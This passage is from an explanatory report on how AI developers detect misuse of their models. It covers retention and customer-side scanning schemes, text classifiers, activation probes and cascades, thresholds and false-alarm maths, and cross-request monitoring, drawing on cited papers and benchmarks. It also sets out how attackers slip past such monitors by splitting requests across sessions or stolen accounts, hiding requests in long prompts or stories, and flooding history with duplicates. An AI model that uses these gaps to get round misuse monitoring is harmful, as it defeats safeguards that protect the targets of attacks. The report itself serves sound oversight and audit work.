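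How often the software searches is less clear. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean scans that last 15 minutes or scans 15 minutes apart. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude found and tested a way into one target within hours. Scans 15 minutes apart might catch such work in progress, but a daily scan would probably come too late.

When the software finds something suspicious, it creates an alert file, which Anthropic calls a "Safety Case" (unrelated to the structured arguments of that name). According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the file gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load the file into its existing security alert software, then review the transcripts and report back to Anthropic.

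That last step is hard to reconcile with Exame's report that staff can't read the stored records. Perhaps staff look up the identifiers in logs the company keeps separately. An auditor should ask the company to demonstrate the step, because a reviewer who can't read a transcript can't tell whether the flag was right.

Anthropic also receives an alert, but it can't open the related data and doesn't use it to train its classifiers. This protects the customer's privacy but limits what Anthropic knows about how well its monitor works. Anthropic relies on customers to tell it which flags were correct, and it can't search the unflagged records for attacks the monitor missed.

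EFS customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so the inventory has to record which of these each customer has chosen. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the Messages API, the ordinary interface for sending prompts to Claude. It does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic stores the agent's transcripts.

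### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system also keeps the existing checks on single exchanges. For customers with zero retention, prompts and answers remain on infrastructure the customer controls. In August OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated systems search the stored text for patterns across related interactions. The announcement doesn't specify how often these searches run or how far back they go.

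The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff see the prompts and answers only if the customer shares them. (Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, since US law requires OpenAI to report them.) A customer who disagrees with the decision can investigate in its own systems and send OpenAI evidence. OpenAI may therefore restrict an account because of an exchange that none of its employees has read, and a legitimate customer may have to give up some privacy to show that it did nothing wrong.

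OpenAI promised a technical paper for September. Its API documentation now cites an appendix of "the Private Safety Processing technical whitepaper", so the paper appears to exist, but the citation doesn't show when it came out. The documentation also lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an option, and customers who use it must set up their own storage.

It also describes a version called Private Retention, in which OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". Because of that exception, an auditor needs to find out who holds the encryption keys. If only the customer had them, OpenAI could not read the logs even under a court order.

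Private Retention may also provide less coverage than its name suggests. In its documentation for at least one interface, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests". Sampling individual requests is a poor way to find an operation that consists of harmless-looking ones. A monitor needs at least two of an operation's requests to connect them. If OpenAI kept each unflagged request with an independent 10% probability, it would retain two or more requests from a five-request attack of this kind only about 8% of the time. The documentation doesn't give the actual rate, and sampling whole sessions or accounts would work better.

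Outsiders also need a way to check that the software behaves as OpenAI describes. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for technical guarantees such as remote attestation, which proves what software a computer is running. An auditor could check such a proof without reading any customer's data. The proof would show that the intended monitor ran, but not how well it found misuse. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such designs.

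### Interim zero retention

The zero retention that Anthropic granted some customers from September leaves a gap by the company's own reasoning. Anthropic had justified the 30-day rule by saying that checking requests one at a time was not enough for these models, but these customers could use the same models with only those checks.

Anthropic limited the arrangement to eligible organisations using Fable for their own internal business applications, and it does not extend to Mythos. The real-time classifiers and the company's enforcement systems still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the permission in response to misuse. However, some companies that build products on Claude may pass the option on to their own business customers, so Anthropic may not deal directly with every organisation involved.

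The interim arrangement on Bedrock lasts until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will retain all traffic to these models for up to 30 days. Anthropic says the arrangement on its own platform is for a limited time but gives no end date.

Zero retention still leaves some records. If a classifier flags a session, Anthropic may keep its contents for up to two years. OpenAI's zero retention removes customer content from its abuse-monitoring logs, but apparently not the classifier results derived from that content. A provider can therefore notice an account that repeatedly triggers flags, but it cannot review the earlier unflagged requests, where a careful attacker would have done most of the work.

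### When the customer is the misuser

Sending alerts to the customer works best when a thief is using the customer's credentials. The customer knows what its staff were meant to be doing, has a strong reason to stop the intruder and can cancel the stolen key immediately. Anthropic cites the theft of business customers' credentials as one reason it monitors across requests.

The arrangement is much weaker if the misuser works for the customer. A member of the security team could receive an alert about their own activity and mark it as a false alarm. The company itself could also be the misuser, for instance if its managers ordered an intrusion into a competitor's systems. Large banks already watch for wrongdoing by their own staff, and Anthropic designed EFS partly with them. A smaller firm, though, may have one person who manages both the AI account and the alerts. Even an honest firm may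 respond slowly, because it now has to staff the alert queue itself (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

Because Anthropic also receives an alert, a dishonest customer can't hide that the software flagged something. But Anthropic can't check the customer's explanation. It could still respond to repeated alerts, set a deadline for replies or require that alerts go to someone who doesn't use the model. The customer also controls the storage, so it could delete the records or withdraw the key before a scan. Unless Anthropic then cuts off access to the model, a guilty customer could use this control to switch off the cross-request monitoring.

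### Models that nobody monitors

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The developer doesn't receive the prompts from these private copies, so it can't monitor them or ban an account for misuse. A company that hosts such a model for others could monitor its customers, but an attacker can avoid this by running the model themselves.

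The use of open-weight models on people's own machines doesn't reduce the coverage figure for a closed model such as Fable, because it isn't part of Fable's traffic. But it does affect what an auditor can infer from the figure. If flags on a closed model fall by half, attackers may have given up or moved to an open-weight model. Some may use both, running the incriminating steps on their own machines and sending the monitored model only requests that look innocent. A developer that also releases open-weight models should list them in its inventory with a coverage of zero.

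### What 80% coverage means

Suppose a developer retains 50% of its traffic itself, automated software scans another 30% in customers' own storage, and classifiers check the remaining 20% only one request at a time. Request-level coverage is 100%, because all of the traffic passes through a request-level monitor. Cross-request coverage is 80%, because it includes only the first two groups. If the developer reported only "100% of traffic monitored", the report would be true but would omit that a fifth of the traffic is not monitored across requests.

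The 80% is also divided into separate bodies of data. The developer can compare any two accounts in its own 50%, but the other 30% is spread across many customers, and the published descriptions of EFS don't mention any comparison of one customer's records with another's. If an attacker used credentials stolen from two of these customers and did half the work through each, each scan would cover only half of the operation. The developer could connect the halves only if both had triggered alerts.

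The monitor covers 80% of traffic, but it may see more or less than 80% of misuse, depending on how misuse is spread across this developer's traffic. The table shows three invented examples.

| | Share of traffic | Misuse spread evenly | Attackers seek out zero retention | Vetting keeps attackers out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained by the developer | 50% | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| Scanned in customer storage | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
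| Checked request by request | 20% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Misuse open to cross-request monitoring | | 80% | 50% | 95% |

Misuse could plausibly be concentrated either in the traffic the developer retains or in the traffic it doesn't. A criminal can open a consumer account far more easily than a company can obtain a zero-retention agreement, which needs the provider's approval, and this would push misuse towards the retained traffic. But someone who knows the rules and can steal credentials will prefer those of a company whose prompts nobody keeps. Ordinary fraudsters may therefore be concentrated in the retained traffic and the most capable attackers in the rest, so a count of cases would not show how much of the potential harm is out of the monitor's view.

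The unit of measurement can also distort the coverage figure. A bank that runs agents all night may produce a large part of a developer's traffic from a handful of accounts. If the monitor cannot see those accounts, it could cover 99% of accounts but only 80% of text, so the developer should report both figures.

It can also check whether misuse is concentrated in one part of the traffic, because request-level monitors run on all three parts. If reviewers confirm far more misuse per million requests in the 20% without retention than in the rest, attackers probably favour that part. A similar rate would be weaker evidence that they don't, because attackers who send only harmless-looking requests raise no request-level flags in any part.

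## Detecting misuse in a single request

Developers use three kinds of detector to score monitored traffic: a classifier that reads the text, a probe that reads the model's activations, and a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. All three are request-level monitors, which score one request or conversation at a time.

Two papers from January 2026 describe such detectors in detail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports tests of detectors for cyber misuse at Google DeepMind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports tests of the second generation of Anthropic's classifiers, but only on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

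### Text classifiers

A text classifier is usually a small language model that the developer has trained further to separate permitted text from forbidden text. Anthropic trains a small Claude model on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written statement of what is allowed. The classifier updates its score as the main model writes its answer, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

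Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer alone. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material or having the model answer in coded language. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the system needed 50% more computation.

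The main drawback of a text classifier is the extra computation, because a separate model has to process everything the user and the main model write. Its typical errors are missing attacks that look unlike its training examples and flagging legitimate work that looks too similar to them.

### Activation probes

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each *token* (a word or part of a word). A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of misuse. It then combines the token scores into one score for the whole text.

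A probe reads numbers that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues found that probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

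To train a probe, the developer runs labelled examples through the protected model and records the activations. Kramár and colleagues used only about 3,200 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 longer conversations that turned malicious. A probe reads the activations of one model, so the developer needs to train a new probe for each new model it releases.

The probe scores every token, but the labels it is trained on apply to whole exchanges. A harmful conversation may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score that paragraph as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scored highest. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not trigger a flag. Their probe still flagged harmless scientific questions more often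 than the text classifiers did.

### Prompted language models

A prompted monitor is an ordinary language model that receives the policy and the conversation and returns a verdict. The verdict can be a score, a label or a written explanation, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models used as evaluators. The developer doesn't need training data and can change what the monitor looks for by editing the instructions, but the developer still needs labelled examples to measure how well the monitor works.

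Better instructions may not improve a prompted monitor much. Kramár and colleagues compared their original prompt with eight alternatives, and none reduced both missed attacks and false positives. Prompted monitors are also expensive. Running one as capable as the main model on every exchange could double the cost of the service.

The prompted monitors in these tests had particular trouble with legitimate security work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions but only 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts. The survey also warns that attackers can manipulate a model used as a judge, because it has to read text they wrote.

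### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier monitor

Developers can reduce the cost with a *cascade*, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and passes selected cases to a more expensive one. Many false alarms from the cheap monitor are acceptable because each leads only to a second look. One of Anthropic's cascades passed on about 10% of traffic, far more than the company could have blocked. Its first stage, a text classifier, accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it read everything. Anthropic then replaced the classifier with a probe, and the cost of the whole system fell to about an eighth of what it had been.

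In this newer system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of their scores. The combination works better than either detector alone because they make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a text classifier's.

In Google DeepMind's cascade, the probe classifies clear cases as harmless or harmful and passes only the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide enough that the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. It did best when it passed on 8% of prompts (about 3%, according to the paper's appendix). Passing on more made the results worse, because Flash got some prompts wrong that the probe had classified correctly.

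OpenAI's first stage checks only the subject of a request. It should miss fewer attacks than a check for intention would, because a subject is easier to recognise, but it also sends every legitimate security question to the slower model.

Both stages of a cascade can miss misuse, which lowers the cascade's recall. If the first stage passes on 95% of misuse and the second flags 90% of the misuse it receives, the cascade's recall is 85.5%.

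### Results for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on several collections of prompts, each difficult in a different way. The harmless prompts included questions about how past breaches worked. The attacks included conversations that became malicious over several turns, requests buried in prompts of up to a million tokens, and requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

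The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The middle column shows the same probe design tuned to flag less.

| Test | Probe | Probe tuned to flag less | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False-positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
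| **Recall** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 91% | 83% | 91% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 97% | 90% | 94% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 74% | 61% | 86% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 98% | 92% | 91% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 58% | 30% | 79% |

A developer could truthfully report the recall of the probe in the first column as any figure from 58% to 98%. An auditor therefore needs the results for each kind of attack and the reasons for thinking that real attackers resemble one collection more than another.

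The prompted model was better at recognising attacks that develop gradually or are disguised as stories, but the probe mistakenly flagged fewer legitimate security questions, which matters for a product that many programmers use. The results come from research datasets that probably contain some wrong labels, and the detectors read only what users sent, not Gemini's answers. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the figures don't measure how well those probes perform in deployment.

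Anthropic has indirect evidence of how well its cyber classifiers work. When they detect cyber use of Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. With the classifiers on, Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber capability, according to *claude fable 5*, a copy of the model's system card. The classifiers must have caught enough of the test tasks to remove most of Fable's advantage. But tasks in capability tests aren't disguised as harmless work, so an attacker who disguises requests might get better results.

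OpenAI tested Astra alone, without the classifiers it uses in production, so the model's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks is not evidence about OpenAI's monitors.

### Results for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse

Cunningham and colleagues tested their systems by offering people rewards of up to $35,000 for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They defined a serious weakness as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

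| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

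Cost has clearly fallen a lot, but it is less clear that the newest system is the hardest to break. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the cascade above it, they would have found between one and two. The comparison is even rougher because the models and some of the questions changed between rounds.

The number of weaknesses found per attempt measures how hard the system is to defeat, but it can't be converted into recall, because many attempts may have failed because the model itself refused or the attack was poor.

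The last column gives the share of queries refused, rightly or wrongly, so it isn't a false-positive rate either. For the newest system, Anthropic measured this share in December 2025 by running the classifiers on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a *shadow deployment*, a trial alongside the existing system. Since some of the refused queries may be real misuse, the false-positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%. The figure gives no information about recall.

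A developer can't assume that a cyber monitor would do as well. Few people have everyday reasons to ask how to make a nerve agent, but dual-use requests are common in security work. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests also somewhat resemble ordinary programming. Anthropic would need separate tests to show that its similar cyber system for Opus 5 has an equally low refusal rate.

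### Choosing a threshold

A score leads to action only when it crosses a threshold, and a developer can set several thresholds for the same monitor. On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 1, the developer might block an answer above 0.95, send anything from 0.7 to 0.95 for review, and log anything from 0.4 to 0.7 in case other evidence appears later. The thresholds differ because a mistake has different consequences for each action. A wrong block interrupts someone's work, an unnecessary review takes up staff time, and an unnecessary log entry uses some storage and reduces privacy somewhat.

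Developers also have options between blocking a request and doing nothing, such as Fable's switch to a weaker model. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This limits what a suspected attacker can do next, but a legitimate user flagged by mistake may also face more refusals long afterwards.

Where to put a threshold depends partly on a judgement about which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues give a false positive on an ordinary prompt a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false positive on a security question 2. They had earlier given a missed attack a weight of only 1. That earlier setting, shown in the middle column of their results, cut false positives by about 70% but nearly doubled the share of short attacks that the probe missed.

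A developer should give missed attacks more weight when the model could do more damage. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber protections similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. For any model, a recall figure is useful only with the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since any monitor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

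### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a developer handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are misuse. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the 100 misuse sessions and about 10,000 of the legitimate ones, so its precision is 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%. Assuming one session per account, banning every flagged account would remove about 111 legitimate users for each attacker.

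| Monitor | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Recall raised to 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Perfect recall hardly changes the precision, while a tenfold lower false-positive rate raises it about ninefold. The reason is easier to see in odds:

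odds of misuse after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

Before a request is flagged, the odds that it is misuse are 1 to 99,999. A flag is strong evidence and multiplies those odds by 900, but this raises them to only about 9 to 1,000. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would increase the multiplier to 9,000 and the odds to about 9 to 100.

The difference determines whether people can review the flags. At ten minutes each, reviewing 10,090 flags in one day would take about 210 people working eight hours. At the lower false-positive rate, 23 people would be enough.

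The developer could instead send the flags to a second monitor. If that monitor also had 90% recall and wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate sessions it received, it would leave 81 true flags and 100 false ones, a precision of 45%. But the first monitor has already misclassified those legitimate sessions, so they are probably harder to judge than average. If they were all security questions, and the second monitor wrongly flagged 14% of them as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, 1,400 false flags would remain and precision would be 5.5%.

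An auditor can't compare a flag rate per query with a flag rate per session. Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of queries, and a coding session may contain dozens of them. If each of 50 queries had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 2.5% of such sessions would contain at least one flag. The real share would be lower because false alarms tend to cluster in the same sessions.

### Why results change in production

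A monitor's test results may not carry over to live traffic, which can differ considerably from the test examples. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, but it refused 0.038% on Anthropic's own traffic. The difference was favorable in this case, but a cyber monitor tuned on general chat could flag far more in a coding product, where harmless requests often mention exploits and passwords.

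Longer inputs can change the detection rate much more. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple probe that averaged its token scores caught 86% of short attacks but only 1% of attacks in very long prompts, because a few suspicious sentences barely affect an average over a million tokens. The detection rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model prompted to detect attacks, fell from 89% to 45%.

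A probe can avoid this dilution by using only the most suspicious tokens in a prompt. But a million-token prompt gives it a million chances to make a mistake, and one such design flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The probe in the results table compromises by averaging over stretches of ten tokens and taking the highest result. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues cut the examples in their probe comparisons to 20,000 tokens, so those comparisons don't show whether their probes have the same problem.

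An agent's working text fills up with files, web pages and program results that the user didn't write, and the monitor reads these too. If an analyst's agent reads a ransomware sample to study it, a monitor that scores all the text together may flag the analyst. An attacker's message may be only "continue", while the evidence is in the commands that the model issues. Kramár and colleagues used detectors that read only inputs, and didn't test whether a monitor could flag an agent's work partway through.

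Neither paper breaks its results down by language. A developer whose training examples are mostly in English can't assume the same recall for requests in Korean or Russian. It needs labelled tests in each language its users write in.

New products bring different users and tasks, so Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on harmless traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another. This is a better check than testing on more of the same traffic, but it doesn't show how the probes would perform on a product that gives the model new tools.

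The software around a monitor can fail too. During development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks even where the classifier was sound. A developer therefore has to test the complete system as users reach it, because testing the classifier alone would not reveal such a bug.

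## Detecting misuse spread over many requests and accounts

Request-level monitors are unlikely to catch an attacker whose requests all look harmless on their own. A thief who wants people's passwords might ask a model for a login page on Monday, a password-reset email on Wednesday and help hosting a website a week later. Web developers ask for all three. Splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts is called *decomposition*. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), it often works even against a monitor that tracks users across conversations.

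To monitor across requests, the developer keeps past activity, in full or as summaries, for as long as its retention arrangements allow. It links requests that seem to come from the same person or group, scores them together, and raises one flag for the whole set. A reviewer then sees the login page, the email and the hosting questions together.

### Linking requests to one attacker

A developer can link requests in several ways, and each can fail by missing a real connection or by joining strangers.

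| Link | What it joins | Misses a connection when | Joins strangers when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Requests in one conversation | The user starts a new conversation | Rarely |
| Account | One customer's conversations | The user has several accounts | Several people share an account or API key |
| Payment method | Accounts that pay with the same card | Each account pays differently | A company pays for all its staff |
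| Device or network address | Accounts used from one machine or connection | The user changes machine or connection | Colleagues share an office network |
| Behaviour | Accounts with similar requests, timing or tools | The user works differently on each account | Many people have the same job |

If a monitor fails to connect one attacker's requests, they look like the work of several harmless users. It can also wrongly connect requests from unrelated people and mistake them for one attacker. Suppose 500 employees share an office network. One asks for a login page, another for a password-reset email and a third for hosting advice. A monitor that links requests by network address would group these into the same set of requests that the thief made. Requiring two links to agree, such as the payment card and the style of the requests, would prevent some of these mistakes but miss more real connections.

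Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that keeping a history helps only as far as the developer can reliably tell which identities belong together. Much of the research assumes that the developer already knows this. For example, Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, test a cross-request monitor on attackers who use a single user ID. They suggest that payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and network addresses would be harder for an attacker to vary, but leave testing these links to future work.

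### Scoring the evidence together

The obvious ways to score a group of requests, adding up or averaging the scores from a request-level monitor, both work poorly. Suppose an attacker makes 500 requests, of which five score 0.2 and the rest 0.01. The total is 5.95 and the average about 0.012. A busy programmer who makes 1,000 requests, all scoring 0.01, has a higher total of 10 and an almost identical average of 0.01. Adding makes heavy users look more suspicious, and averaging dilutes a few suspicious requests just as it dilutes a few suspicious sentences in a very long prompt.

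Isak and Dressman instead check whether the pieces a user has obtained fit together. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks each capability on the list as present (1) or absent (0). The monitor combines these marks into one record per user, in which a capability stays at 1 once any session has supplied it:

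user's record = session 1 OR session 2 OR session 3 …

If one session gives (1, 0, 0), the next (0, 0, 0) and a third (0, 1, 0), the record is (1, 1, 0), or two of the three capabilities. Harmless sessions and repeated requests for the same capability don't change the record. The monitor flags the user when the record contains a chosen share of the capabilities an attack needs.

The monitor ignores what users say about their purpose, because an attacker can easily invent an innocent one. But an authorised tester preparing a phishing exercise would build up the same record as a thief. The record also never shrinks, so a web developer who uses the model for years may well collect a login form, an email template and hosting instructions from unrelated projects. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to an attack reduced detection only slightly, but they don't report how many innocent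 users would eventually cross the threshold. Deleting old entries would help those users, but the monitor would then miss patient attackers. The monitor also detects only attacks that the experts have broken down in advance.

### Rereading the history or keeping a record

The simplest cross-request monitor rereads the user's entire history each time a new message arrives. It loses no information, but the total amount of text it reads grows roughly with the square of the history's length. With 100 messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once does 100 readings, while one that rereads from the beginning does 5,050. With 1,000 messages, the first does 1,000 readings and the second does 500,500. A long history may also not fit into the monitor's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

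A monitor can use less compute by judging only the activity that seems most relevant. Isak and Dressman compared their running record with a monitor that selects a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judges them together, and with one that judges each session separately. On 336 simulated scenarios, judging sessions separately caught 44.6% of attacks, selecting 20 messages caught 72.0%, and the running record caught 75.0%.

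Most of the gain therefore came from looking across sessions at all. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the running record's lead over the 20 messages is about five attacks, too few to show that it is better. Isak and Dressman didn't test a monitor that rereads the full history, so their results don't show how much either shortcut loses.

The selection method is weak against repetition, because repeated messages can fill all 20 places and push out the rest of the attack. When Isak and Dressman added 25 copies of one session, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the monitor using this method and from 73% to 66% for the running record. Duplicates can't remove anything from the running record, so its decline probably reflects inconsistent readings by the language model. With fewer copies, the results also moved up and down by ten percentage points or more, and 100 attacks are too few to settle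 small differences.

None of the three monitors would be precise enough to use alone. The reported scores imply that about 95% of the running record's flags were correct on a test set with roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases. Assuming an equal split, it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless cases. At the same error rates, but with one attacker in every 10,000 users, about 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

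*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a monitor that retrieves earlier requests that seem to serve the same hidden goal as the new one, even when their subjects differ, and classifies them together. This requires a searchable store of sensitive conversations. The paper's experiments show that splitting an attack across sessions can work. They don't measure how often attackers do this against deployed models, because that would require production logs the researchers did not have.

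### How Anthropic summarises activity

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how Anthropic analyses summaries of users' activity, in this case to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a fraudster generating fake clicks on advertisements, and a reviewer can tell which only by seeing many such requests.

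A language model first summarises each interaction, recording what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the languages used. This can shorten an interaction from hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. If a user had 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the monitor would have to read 30 million tokens. Summaries of 300 tokens each would reduce this to 90,000, which fits in the context window of many models.

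The model then reads the summaries together, usually for one user at a time, and writes a report on how that person uses Claude. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. A reviewer reads it and, if the use looks like a violation, checks the cited interactions along with a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the interactions the model cites would tend to support its conclusion.

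This method can find misuse that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic instructs the model to report clearly harmful behaviour even if it isn't on the list of harms, and the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way. Isak and Dressman's running record would have missed those attempts unless an expert had already added that kind of attack to it.

However, a summary can leave out a detail that matters only in light of other requests. When Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions, they judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful and 98% complete enough. But they compared each summary only with its own interaction. "The user built a login page" might be a fair summary of one conversation, yet omit whose login page it was. That detail becomes important only when the same user later asks for an email to that organisation's staff.

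User-level reports are harder to check. Anthropic compared the harm levels in these reports with reviewers' judgements, but Sumers and colleagues give no recall or precision figures. Reviewers read a user's interactions only if the report looked suspicious, so they would tend to miss a harmful user whose report looked innocent.

The results also date from early 2025, and none come from cyberattacks. Apart from the work of known red-teamers, the worst behaviour Anthropic had found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. At the time, the company was extending the method to cyber misuse.

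Another Anthropic system, Clio, summarises interactions and groups similar ones across many users. Such a system could show that dozens of new accounts were asking for variations of the same tool, which a report on any single account would not reveal. Investigators would still need other evidence, such as shared payment details, to tell whether the accounts belonged to one attacker or to many students on the same course.

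### The Oxford benchmark

Most tests of monitors measure only whether the monitor flagged an attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also measures when the monitor flagged it. The three Oxford researchers created about 6,200 *traces*, records of an AI agent's conversation with a user, including the agent's tool commands and their results.

The decomposition traces cover 582 harmful goals, which earlier researchers had each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 ordinary tasks in the same form. Each harmful trace also has a second version with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. Another 1,644 traces follow a harmful conversation up to a point where the agent refuses. The remaining 2,828 concern *prompt injection*, in which hostile text in an email or web page contains instructions to the agent that its user never gave.

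Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on these traces. Most were language models that read the conversation as it unfolded and gave scores from 1 to 10. A monitor flagged a trace at the first message whose score reached a chosen threshold.

#### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues define a *harm window* to judge the timing of a flag. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the command that achieves the attacker's goal. They treat a first flag inside the window as well timed. One example is their 72-message trace of a phishing attack on a fictional company, with messages numbered 0 to 71.

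| Message | What the agent does | Timing of a first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email meant to trick employees into revealing passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email | In the window |
| 41–44 | Collects passwords from the replies | In the window |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Announces that it will send stolen financial data to the attacker | In the window |
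| 68 | Sends the data | In the window |
| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Late |

The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so it is 44 messages long, compared with a median of 10 for decomposition attacks. It starts at message 25 rather than 14 because a draft harms nobody until someone sends it.

A flag inside this window may still come too late to prevent much of the damage. A flag at message 67 could stop the agent from sending the financial data, but the attacker would already have the passwords and access to the portal. A flag at message 14 earns no credit, although it might have prevented the whole attack. A developer that wants to protect the victim might reasonably prefer a flag at message 14, if its monitor doesn't also flag too many people who write harmless emails.

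#### Recall and timing

Pramod and colleagues let each monitor flag at most 10% of the harmless traces and measured how many attacks it flagged. They also report the AUC, which is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful trace above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the monitor always ranks them correctly.

The table gives the results for decomposition with Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. The two timing columns show the share of attacks first flagged within the harm window. For the "best threshold" column, Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test traces. For the last column, they set the threshold beforehand on a separate sample of harmless traces and averaged the results over 500 such samples.

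| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | Well timed, best threshold | Well timed, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall purpose | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 26% |
| Quotations extracted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 36% |

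Monitors recognise decomposition better when they read the conversation so far. All nine models tested both ways had a higher AUC when judging the purpose of the whole conversation than when judging one message at a time. Mixing in harmless requests made little difference, lowering the Gemma monitors' recall by one to five percentage points.

The monitor that judged only extracted quotations did about as well as the one that judged the full conversation. This suggests that a verdict doesn't require the whole text. But another model reread the conversation at each step to choose the quotations, so the result doesn't show that monitoring can work without reading all of it.

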